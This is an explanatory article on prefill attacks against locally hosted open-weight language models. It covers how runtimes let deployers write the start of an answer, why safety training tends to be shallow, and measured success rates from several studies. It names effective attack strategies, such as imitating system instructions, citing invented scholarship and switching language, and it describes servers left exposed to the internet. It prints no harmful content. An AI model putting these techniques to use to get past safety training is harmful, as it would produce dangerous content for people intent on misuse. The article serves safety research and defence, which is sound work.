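# Safety risks of locally hosted language models: prefilled answers, sampling settings and control of the runtime

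## What does the person who runs a language model control that a customer of a hosted service does not?

A locally hosted language model is a large language model that a person or organisation runs on hardware they control. This requires an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone with the hardware can download and run. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The other common arrangement is a hosted API, where the provider runs the model on its own servers and customers send requests over the network.

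Developers usually give both downloadable and hosted chat models safety training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so its effects are included in the download, but the filters, account checks and monitoring that a provider builds around a hosted model are not. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that runs the model, also controls the runtime, which is the software that loads the weights, builds the model's input and picks each piece of output. Widely used runtimes include Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp.

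A deployer can use the runtime to write the first words of the model's answer, called a prefill, and have the model continue from there. A prefill attack uses a prefill to make a model continue an answer it would have refused to begin. This often works because safety training mostly shapes how an answer begins.

### The generation loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each with a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model's weights determine only the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The runtime then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer or the runtime reaches a length limit.

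Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put the loop in formal terms. Call the request x and the tokens of the answer y₁, y₂ and so on. At step t the runtime draws the next token from

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the model's probabilities given the request and everything in the answer so far. In a prefill, someone fixes the first k tokens in advance; write them ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ. The first token that the model has any part in is then number k+1, which the runtime draws from

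P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

The two expressions have the same form. The model computes the second exactly as it would if it had produced the first k tokens itself.

### How a conversation becomes one text

As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. (Hugging Face runs the main public site for downloading open-weight models.) Its developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on texts laid out as messages. Each message has a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for what the person writes, or "assistant" for the model's answers. The chat template is the fixed format that turns a list of these messages into the single text the model reads, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends.

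In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system message asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction and an end marker, then does the same for the user's question. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant turn, where the model's answer goes. The model continues from there, and since the most likely continuation is a reply in pirate dialect, it begins with "Matey" and explains that helicopters are not food. If the runtime leaves out the final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

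The format differs between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base model, and a model performs far worse with the wrong markers. So the roles are a convention that the model learned in training. The assistant's turn is whatever text follows the assistant marker, and whoever assembles the text decides what goes there.

The model has no reliable way to distinguish who wrote which part of its input, because that input is a list of token numbers. A sentence the model generated and the same sentence typed by someone else into the assistant turn produce the same numbers in the same positions. The model may assign inserted words a low probability, which hints that it did not generate them, but people also ask models for unusual openings, and sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token.

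The runtime can help protect the boundaries between roles from users by treating any marker they type as ordinary text. llama.cpp's *README.md* describes a switch for this in the part of the server that converts text to tokens, where typed markers become real markers by default. This protection does not restrict a deployer, who writes the markers.

### What people use prefills for

Developers usually use prefilling to fix the format of a model's output. A program that needs an answer in JSON, a common data format, can start the answer with an opening brace and the name of the first field. The model then completes the record instead of adding an introductory sentence that would break the program. Hugging Face recommends prefilling to make a model follow instructions more accurately when the developer knows how the reply should start. The runtime removes the end marker from the last assistant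 message, so the model continues from where the text stops.

Prefilling can also resume an answer that stopped too soon. llama.cpp's web chat page has a "Continue" button that, according to the change note *server, webui*, sends the unfinished answer back as a prefill.

For models that write out their reasoning before the final answer, the effect of a prefill depends on where it is placed. A prefill in the final answer closes the reasoning stage before generation starts, so the model answers without reasoning first. The prefill can also go in the reasoning stage, which then stays open, and the model continues reasoning that someone else began. Hugging Face documents both methods.

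All three runtimes can control format without a prefill, by constraining the output to a schema and discarding any token that would break the required structure. A deployer can therefore often forbid prefilling and still get structured output. However, a narrow enough pattern can also dictate the opening words of the answer, as a prefill does.

Engineers also use "prefill" in an unrelated sense, for the phase in which a model processes its prompt. A runtime can process all the prompt's tokens together but must generate the answer one token at a time, so it schedules the two phases differently. Modular's *max serve*, the manual for another runtime's server, describes a setting that adds a delay before "a prefill batch". That setting controls scheduling and does not affect who writes the answer. Every request goes through the prefill phase, so a reader who searches a configuration file for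 "prefill" may find only performance settings.

### The controls, one by one

The table compares what a deployer can do through the runtime with what a hosted API usually allows its customers. The right-hand column is a rough guide, because providers differ in what they allow and change it over time.

| Control | Deployer of an open-weight model | Customer of a hosted API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes, replaces or drops it | Usually yes, within the provider's rules |
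| Chat template | Replaces it, or bypasses it and writes the whole text | Usually no |
| Earlier assistant messages | Writes any history, including answers the model never gave | Usually yes |
| Start of the answer | Writes it | Depends on the provider and the model |
| Sampling settings | Sets all of them | Usually a few, within limits |
| Input and output filters | Installs, changes or removes them | No, the provider runs them |
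| Logs | Keeps them or not | No control over the provider's own records |
| Weights | Edits, retrains or extends them | No, though some providers sell fine-tuning on their own terms |

A hosted customer has some influence over the text that the model reads. A request normally includes the system prompt and the message history, and the customer can put invented assistant messages into that history. Unlike a prefill, such a message ends with a marker that the template adds, so the model starts a new answer after it, and that answer can still open with a refusal.

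The person who runs a model locally has clearly more control over the template than a customer of a hosted service. Ollama accepts a system prompt with each request, which overrides the one stored with the model. It also has a "raw" mode that applies no template, so the caller writes the markers as well as the messages. llama.cpp uses the template in the model's file unless the deployer supplies another. Its server can also return the formatted text of a conversation without running the model, so that a developer can edit the text first. As an example, llama.cpp's developers suggest changing the opening of the model's response.

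vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the guide to version 0.9.0 of that runtime's network interface, gives a useful view of the difference because vLLM imitates OpenAI's hosted API and lists what it adds. Among the additions are a field that replaces the chat template for a single request and another that leaves the final message open for the model to continue. Both are settings of the individual request, so anyone who can send the server an unfiltered request can use them.

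In llama.cpp, prefilling is on by default. If the last message in a request has the assistant role, the model continues it unless the deployer has switched this off, according to the August 2026 *llama-server* manual page from Debian, a Linux distribution that packages the program. isaac-mcfadyen (2025), the contributor who added the off switch, agreed with a commenter that prefilling would have been better as an option to switch on. But it had already been the default for a week or two, and reversing that would have broken more. The commenter believed that OpenAI's API does not normally behave this way. Other hosted services have offered prefilling, and llama.cpp's developers describe their feature as similar to the one in the API for Claude, Anthropic's model.

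Sampling settings control how the runtime picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Temperature makes the choice more or less random, while top-k and top-p exclude unlikely tokens. The Debian page gives llama.cpp's defaults as a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95. It also lists more than a dozen other options, including one that raises or lowers the chance of any token the caller names. vLLM also supports settings that OpenAI's API lacks, such as top-k. By default, vLLM uses the values that a model's creator recommends in a file published with the weights, but a deployer can turn this off at launch.

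Providers use filters and logs to notice abuse. A hosted service can place separate classifiers before and after the model. As Struppek and colleagues point out, someone who runs an open-weight model locally can disable such filters, which leaves the model's own training as the main safeguard. Logging is also optional in llama.cpp, which saves prompts to a folder only if the deployer turns that setting on. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can watch for patterns of misuse and close an account. *Silent Brothers*, a study of local deployments by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, discusses this difference at length.

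The most fundamental thing a deployer controls is the model's weights. The deployer can retrain the model or, with less effort, load an adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour. llama.cpp can load adapters at startup and adjust their strength for each request. It also accepts control vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction without changing the stored weights.

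### Three cases

The same controls create different risks depending on who holds them and what that person wants.

In the first case, the deployer wants harmful output. The deployer has every control in the table, and no one else sees the requests. Safety training is the only obstacle, and the deployer can attack it by any means, including changing the weights. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers whose system prompts followed standard "uncensored" templates that explicitly remove safety guardrails. There may be more, since the researchers could only count prompts that the servers revealed. The count also does not show what the operators did with the models.

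In the second case, an honest deployer builds an application that accidentally gives end users these controls, although they should have only the access the deployer grants. Suppose a school runs a homework helper with a careful system prompt, but the application forwards requests from the student's browser to the runtime unchecked. A student who alters the request can then replace the system prompt or write the start of the answer. Turning off prefilling on the server may not prevent this. According to *server, webui*, llama.cpp now accepts a request field that triggers prefilling regardless of the server's setting, a change its developers made for compatibility with vLLM. The application's safeguard fails in this case, and the deployer has every reason to fix it.

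The third case is an outsider who reaches an unprotected server. Default settings only partly prevent this. Ollama and llama.cpp accept connections only from the machine they run on by default, but SentinelLABS note that changing one setting opens Ollama to the internet. llama.cpp requires no access key unless the deployer sets one, and its instructions for Docker, a tool for packaging software, have the server listen on all network interfaces. Even a key is not always enough, because vLLM's developers warn that theirs protects only some of the server's addresses and leaves many other sensitive ones open.

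Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys counted 175,108 different Ollama servers reachable from the public internet, in 130 countries. Fewer were open at any one time, since the researchers saw 36% of the servers only once and about 23,000 persistent servers produced most of the observations. Nearly half of the servers advertised tool calling, the ability to run functions in other software, so an intruder could in principle use them to do more than generate text. The scan measured exposure, and the number of servers that outsiders have misused is unknown.

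## Why does writing the start of an answer get past a refusal?

A prefill works on many models because safety training mainly makes them less likely to start a harmful answer and has much less effect on how likely they are to continue one.

### The arithmetic of a prefill

A model's probability of producing a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token. For a harmful answer with tokens h₁ to hₙ, given the request x, this is

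P(h₁, …, hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × … × P(hₙ | x, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁).

One very small factor makes the whole product very small. Safety training can therefore make harmful answers rare by lowering only the first factor, or the first few. A prefill of k tokens removes the first k factors:

P(hₖ₊₁, …, hₙ | x, h₁, …, hₖ) = P(hₖ₊₁ | x, h₁, …, hₖ) × … × P(hₙ | x, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁).

The remaining product can be large if all the small factors were among the first k. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case, in which the first harmful token has probability 0 and the rest of the answer has probability 1 once that token is in place. Such a model never produces the harmful answer by itself, but always completes it if someone supplies the first token.

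An invented example with less extreme numbers shows the same effect. Suppose every answer to a harmful request opens with either a refusal or a compliant phrase, and harmful content never follows a refusal. Before safety training, the model opens compliantly 70% of the time and goes on to harmful content in 90% of those cases, so 63% of its answers are harmful. Ordinary safety training cuts compliant openings to 1%, but harmful content still follows 90% of them. The last row of the table shows a model whose training also covered what comes after a compliant opening.

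| Invented model | Compliant openings | Harm after a compliant opening | Harmful answers, no prefill | Harmful answers, compliant prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 70% | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| Ordinary safety training | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Training that also covers later tokens | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 5% |

A test that only sends harmful requests and counts refusals would barely distinguish the two trained models. Out of 330 requests, a tester would expect about three harmful answers from one model and probably none from the other. With a compliant prefill, the expected counts rise to 297 and about 17, respectively.

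### The experiments of 2024

Qi and colleagues published their account in June 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The models they tested are now old, but later work still builds on their experiments. They introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its answer. They compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, with the safety-trained chat versions. They tested the models with requests from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

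The chat models' refusals nearly always began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat version with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues then prefilled the base models' answers with refusals. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. With one of five short refusal openings, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the wording. Llama's rate was 14.4% with "I apologize" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfil it.

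The chat models gave no harmful answers with any of these openings, and the base models came close to matching that. This shows that training could make a model look safe by changing only a few tokens. To find out whether safety training does this, the researchers measured where the chat models differ from their base versions.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. At one position in an answer, let P(v) be the chat model's probability for token v and Q(v) the base model's. The divergence is

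D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)),

summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. In the invented example, treating the opening as a choice between two tokens and using natural logarithms, the divergence between the model before and after ordinary safety training is about 1.14 at the opening. After a compliant opening it is zero, because both versions then behave identically.

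The researchers generated a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They fed these answers to each chat model and its base version and compared the predictions token by token. In both families, the KL divergence between the predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. KL divergence reflects any difference, including style and formatting, so a high value does not by itself show that safety training caused it. The low values later in the answer are more informative, since they mean that the chat model continues a harmful text much as its base version would.

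Finally, they prefilled the chat models with longer and longer pieces of the same harmful answers, and the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average over three runs was 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, as the account predicts. The rate then levelled off, and more than 40% of the continuations were still not harmful with 40 prefilled tokens. The model may keep some tendency to refuse later in the answer, or some continuations may have been too poor for the judge to count as harmful.

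The same weakness helps explain some attacks that change only the request. In an adversarial suffix attack, a program searches for text to add to the end of a harmful request. Qi and colleagues point out that these programs usually look for the text most likely to make the model start with an affirmative opening, after which the model writes the rest of the answer itself. Someone who can prefill the answer can write that opening directly, without a search.

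### Why training leaves the gap

Developers usually begin safety training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For a harmful request, the example is normally a refusal from the first word. People do not naturally write answers that explain the first steps of something dangerous and then decline to continue, so the training data contains almost no examples of stopping after a harmful beginning.

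Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a similar gap for a different reason. The model generates its own answers, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it produces very few compliant openings for training to penalise. In the invented example, a thousand sampled answers would include about ten compliant openings, or about one if the share fell to 0.1%.

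The preference data may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one often lies in the early tokens. Their finding concerns preference data in general, so it supports the account only indirectly.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the argument about reinforcement learning into mathematics. Each complete answer gets a harm score between 0 and 1. Let Hₜ be the expected score once the first t tokens are in place, averaged over all the ways the model might finish. Young proves that position t contributes

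E[Cov(Hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

to the gradient of expected harm, which tells training how to change the weights. The covariance, Cov, measures whether two quantities vary together. If every possible next token would leave the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and training has no reason to prefer one token over another. Young calls the point after which the outcome is settled the "harm horizon". Positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient.

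The invented model shows how this signal fades. Young defines the "harm information" at a position as the average squared change in expected harm when that token arrives. Before safety training, expected harm starts at 0.63, and the opening moves it to either 0.90 or 0. The harm information is therefore about 0.170 for the opening and 0.063 for the rest of the answer. After ordinary safety training, these figures fall to about 0.008 and 0.0009. The second figure is 70 times smaller because compliant openings have become 70 times rarer. As the model learns to refuse at the start, it loses most of the signal it could have used to learn to refuse later.

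Young also proves that, under a mild condition, the gradient at a position is at most a constant times the square root of that position's harm information. The gradient can therefore be small without being zero. It would be exactly zero only if the opening determined whether the whole answer was harmful, and real answers can turn harmful late. The proof also takes the harm score as given, whereas developers estimate it with a model that can be wrong.

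A model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first tokens also changes its predictions for later ones. Young predicts that a chat model will differ somewhat from its base version late in an answer but will be no more likely to stop partway through harmful text and refuse. Testing this requires measuring both the KL divergence between the two models late in an answer and the probability of a refusal there.

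Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation that covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so a token at 2% gets a strong push and one at 95% gets hardly any. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives the next words a high probability, so training on them changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if these later probabilities are close to 1, training mostly changes the early tokens.

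Their measurements support only a weaker version of that assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but settled at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reasonably point out that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do. But a token with 50% probability still receives a substantial training signal, so the proof better explains why the signal weakens than why it would almost disappear.

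Even a strong training signal on the later words of a refusal might not stop prefills from working. Those words follow the beginning of a refusal, so the model learns from them how to finish refusing. A prefill makes the model continue from the beginning of a harmful answer, which the training examples rarely contain.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, blame token-by-token training. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. This would apply to any fine-tuning on long answers, so the explanation is less specific to refusals. The explanations are compatible, so more than one of these effects may operate in the same model.

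### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Work from 2025 found the pattern in newer models. Bach and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.5 later on. The later value is well above zero, which fits half of Young's prediction. However, the measurement does not show whether the remaining difference helps the model refuse. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the prefill-length test with 100 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and attack success again rose with prefill length.

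Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to produce long harmful answers, gave other models the first part of each answer and checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. On AdvBench, a prefill of 25 tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model, kept refusing with longer prefills, but its refusal rate still fell below 25% with 100 tokens. So the depth of safety training varies between models. Because the test counts only refusals, an answer that drifted into something harmless without refusing would still count as a failure.

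A different kind of training can change the pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request, commits to a decision and then replies. It reports that the divergence caused by this training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The concentration in the first few tokens therefore seems to result from how developers usually train models to refuse. However, when the researchers overwrote the decision, they could make the reply more or less safe, so someone who can write that part of the answer can still influence the rest.

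### What depth does not explain

Harmful text can also redirect a model when it appears long after the start of an answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted short harmful passages at random points in refusals and let the models continue. On HEx-PHI, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. In a separate test, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals and inserted 25-token passages. The attack succeeded 76.6% of the time at random positions and 75.3% at the start of the answer, averaged over three runs.

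The model in that test had already begun to refuse, so protecting the first few tokens would not have been enough. The result shows that a model can follow a harmful passage even when it is inserted after the answer has begun. The conditional-probability account still holds, because every later token depends on the text before it, including the inserted passage.

The result also limits the scope of an earlier mathematical analysis, *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which models an answer as a chain of states and assumes that the answer never leaves a refusal once it has entered one. That may be a fair approximation when the model writes the whole answer, but it fails when someone else, such as a deployer, can insert text.

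A model's internal activity often contains information about the harm even while the model continues a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use this activity to detect harmful content partway through an answer. When they inserted the marker that opens the assistant turn into the middle of a harmful answer, well-trained models often began to refuse.

They suggest that training ties refusals to this marker, because refusals in the training data almost always come straight after it. If so, "shallow" partly means that the model learned to refuse in one place. A prefill leaves the marker in place but puts compliant text between it and the next token the model generates.

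Depth also does not fully explain jailbreak prompts, which get past refusals by rewording the request and let the model write its own opening. Xie and colleagues studied the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity found by comparing a model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the pattern makes a model refuse even harmless requests, while removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Jailbreak prompts made the model's activity match this pattern less closely before the answer began. A model trained to recover from harmful openings could therefore still fail to refuse if a prompt weakens this pattern.

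## How well does prefilling work on current open-weight models?

Prefilling works on every family of open-weight models tested in the largest study so far. An attacker who can try many prefills gets a harmful answer to nearly every request from most of these models, including some that almost always refuse the same requests when asked plainly. The success rate of a single prefill varies much more, depending on the model and the wording.

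In 2023, *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, by Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, showed that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. Other researchers then refined the method, but Struppek and two colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, point out that most of them tested only a few models and a few kinds of prefill. They tried to fill that gap with their own study, released in February 2026. They also presented the paper at ICML 2026 with the same abstract, but the detailed figures here come from the February version.

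### How the FAR.AI study worked

The study covered 50 models from six developers: Alibaba's Qwen3 family, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models derived from it, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. Thirteen of the 50 were base models, so their results provide little evidence of how well safety training withstands prefilling.

The main test set was ClearHarm, which contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Ambiguous requests would make the results less reliable, because a model can reasonably answer a borderline request and a tester might count that answer as a safety failure. The researchers also used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests on a wider range of subjects, including disinformation, illegal goods and violence.

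The study used 23 prefill strategies, some new and some borrowed, each a general kind of opening. Some agree to help, some invoke an invented authority and some scramble the spelling. Every request was tested with five variants of each strategy, or 115 prefills per request. A publicly available model with its refusals removed wrote most of the prefills, which suggests that an attacker needs little writing skill. None of the strategies imitated the habits of a particular target model.

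Two guard models, which are separate models that classify inputs or outputs as harmful or not, judged the answers. The first, gpt-oss-safeguard, rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help someone carry out the harmful request, and the researchers rescaled this to between 0 and 1. The second, Qwen3Guard, gave only a yes or no, which they counted as 1 or 0. In the main results, an answer was a success only if both judges scored it at 0.8 or more. For gpt-oss-safeguard, that means at least 4 out of 5, a rating for detailed guidance that is highly likely to work. An answer that agreed to help but offered nothing useful would fail this test. The researchers did not show either judge the prefill, so harmful wording in it could not raise the score.

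The researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, matching the number of prefilled tries, to separate the effect of the prefills from that of repeated tries. Sampling is partly random, so a model that usually refuses a request may occasionally comply. If a model complied 1% of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 115 tries would be 1 − 0.99¹¹⁵, or about 69%.

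### Two ways to count successes

Struppek and colleagues report two attack success rates for each model. Let S(r, a) be 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. With N requests, the two rates are

best strategy = maxₐ (1/N) Σᵣ S(r, a)

any strategy = (1/N) Σᵣ maxₐ S(r, a).

The first is the success rate of the strongest single strategy. The second is the share of requests for which at least one of the 23 strategies succeeds. An invented example with four requests and two strategies shows the difference.

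| Invented request | Strategy A works | Strategy B works | Any strategy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |
| Success rate | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 75%. The any-strategy rate is always at least as high as the best-strategy rate, because it includes every request on which the best strategy succeeds, plus any on which only other strategies succeed.

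The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who already knows which strategy works best on the model and tries five variants of it. Someone who picked a strategy blindly would usually do worse, since the researchers identified the best one only after seeing all the results. The any-strategy rate applies to an attacker who will make up to 115 attempts per request and can recognise a useful answer among the failures. This is realistic on a local machine, where no provider notices the failed attempts.

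### Results for the large models

The table gives results on ClearHarm for seven large models. The two "plain" columns use no prefill. The first shows the best result among 23 groups of five tries, so it uses the same number of tries as the best-strategy column. The second counts all 115 tries, the same number as the any-strategy column.

| Model | Plain, best five tries | Plain, 115 tries | Best prefill strategy | Any prefill strategy |
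|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning stage skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

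The study's main text lists Qwen3-Next Instruct among the models for which the best strategy exceeded 90%, but the detailed results give 87.2%. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

Kimi-K2-Thinking is the clearest example of a model that looks safe in an ordinary test. For 91% of the requests, 115 tries without a prefill produced no answer that both judges counted as harmful. With prefills, the model gave at least one such answer to every request. Repeated trying therefore explains very little of the attack's success on this model.

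DeepSeek-R1 differs because its rate without a prefill is 83%, so a patient user hardly needs one, although prefills still help someone who wants an answer within a few tries. The 83% depends heavily on the test set. On StrongREJECT, the model gave harmful answers to only 21.7% of requests over 115 tries without a prefill.

Prefilling remained effective on StrongREJECT. For the large models in the table other than Llama 4 Maverick, the any-strategy rate ranged from 79.6% to 96.5%, while the rate for 115 plain tries never exceeded 22%. On ClearHarm, for the three models that Struppek and colleagues compared with copies edited to remove refusals from the weights, the any-strategy rates were roughly as high as the edited copies' rates.

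### Larger models are not safer

Larger models often refuse plain requests more reliably, but the study found no similar improvement against prefills. Over 115 tries without a prefill, the smallest safety-trained Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) gave a harmful answer to 88.8% of the ClearHarm requests, and the largest (405 billion) to 67.0%. With any prefill strategy, the rates were 96.6% and 97.2%.

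Rates this close to 100% leave little room for model size to make a visible difference, so the best-strategy rate is a fairer test of its effect. It was 87.2% for the smallest Llama 3 model, 90% to 95% for the models in between, and 91.1% for the largest.

In one series, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the larger models were more vulnerable, with any-strategy rates of 69.8% at 4 billion parameters, 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the architecture may explain such exceptions, since the larger Qwen models use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. But the Instruct models of the same sizes, which answer without a reasoning stage, had rates of 85.5%, 96.6% and 96.6%. The two largest sizes use the same architecture in both versions, so differences in training probably matter at least as much.

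### A simple test understates the problem

Prefilling a short, general statement of willingness to help, an obvious way to check a model, was one of the weaker strategies. Even with five variants, it succeeded on an average of 19.6% of ClearHarm requests across six large models. Naming the subject of the request in the same kind of opening raised the average to 47.1%.

The strongest strategy, which imitates an instruction from the system that runs the model, averaged 73.7%. An opening that cites invented scholarly work averaged 67.5%, and one that announces a set of instructions averaged 67.3%. Strategies that disrupt the text, for example by reversing words or splitting them with punctuation, did badly.

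A tester who used only the general opening might therefore conclude that a model resists four attacks in five, even though another opening would succeed most of the time. Similarly, a defence that blocks a standard opening may still fail against others, so a low success rate means little unless the researchers say which prefills they used and how many they tried.

No single strategy worked best on every model. Switching to another language worked particularly well on gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Different strategies also often succeeded on different requests, as shown by the large gap between the best-strategy and any-strategy rates for GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Next Thinking.

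### Where the harmful text appears in reasoning models

In the main tests of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 reasoning models, the researchers placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning stage. When an attack succeeded, almost all of the harmful text typically appeared in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer.

Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successes. They read a selection by hand and found that the harmful text was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. Counting them as successes makes sense for a deployer, who can read everything the model generates, including harmful text that comes before a refusal. It would overstate the danger in an application that successfully withholds the reasoning and shows end users only the final answer.

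OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to 25% of requests when attackers prefilled its reasoning stage and to at least 99% when they skipped that stage.

Skipping the reasoning stage made some models harder to attack and others easier. For DeepSeek-R1, the best-strategy success rate fell from 96.1% to 66.5%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose from 55.3% to 89.4%. Newer Qwen models mostly kept reasoning despite the attempt to skip it. So a reasoning stage can protect a model or give an attacker another place to insert text, depending on how the developer trained the model.

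Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the large models, but its measured resistance depends on the scoring. The best strategy succeeded on 87.7% of ClearHarm requests according to the first judge and 97.2% according to the second, but only 32.4% when both judges had to agree on the same answer. Requiring agreement made almost no difference for the Instruct version, which had a rate of 87.2%, compared with 88.8% by the first judge alone. The two versions may differ because the judges score harmful reasoning followed by a refusal differently, which would affect only models that reason. Prefilling greatly increased the success rate on all of these measures, since the rate for plain requests was below 8% on each.

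The model was also less resistant to a prefill the researchers wrote specifically for it, which succeeded on 54.8% of requests. A further change to the attack raised the rate to 83.8%. The lower success rate of ready-made prefills therefore understates the risk from a determined attacker.

### What a prefill does to accuracy

An attack is less useful if it makes the model worse at its task. To measure this, the researchers added prefills to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and compared accuracy with and without them. They tested gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning stage skipped, along with both versions of Qwen3-Next.

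Without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of the problems. Almost every strategy reduced this by 10 to 54 percentage points. The loss was 17.4 points for the strategy that was strongest on average, and 37.7 and 33.9 points for the next two. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average loss was smaller, at 14.8 points.

Qwen3-Next's MATH-500 score, by contrast, dropped little or not at all with most prefilling strategies. The main exceptions were strategies that disrupted the text, which also worked poorly as attacks. The Thinking version still used its reasoning stage after prefilling, while the Instruct version doesn't have one.

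Skipping the reasoning stage therefore seems to cause much of the performance loss for gpt-oss-120b. The prefill's wording also matters, because the loss varied widely between strategies that all skipped this stage. A prefill written for this model reduced the loss on MATH-500 to 4.8 points and still succeeded on 92.2% of the ClearHarm requests. Its harmful answers were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the ready-made strategies.

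Struppek and colleagues argue that many harmful requests depend on factual knowledge and need little reasoning, so weaker performance in mathematics may not matter much to an attacker. This is plausible for the requests in ClearHarm, but less convincing for long technical tasks in which one early mistake spoils the result.

### What the success rates leave open

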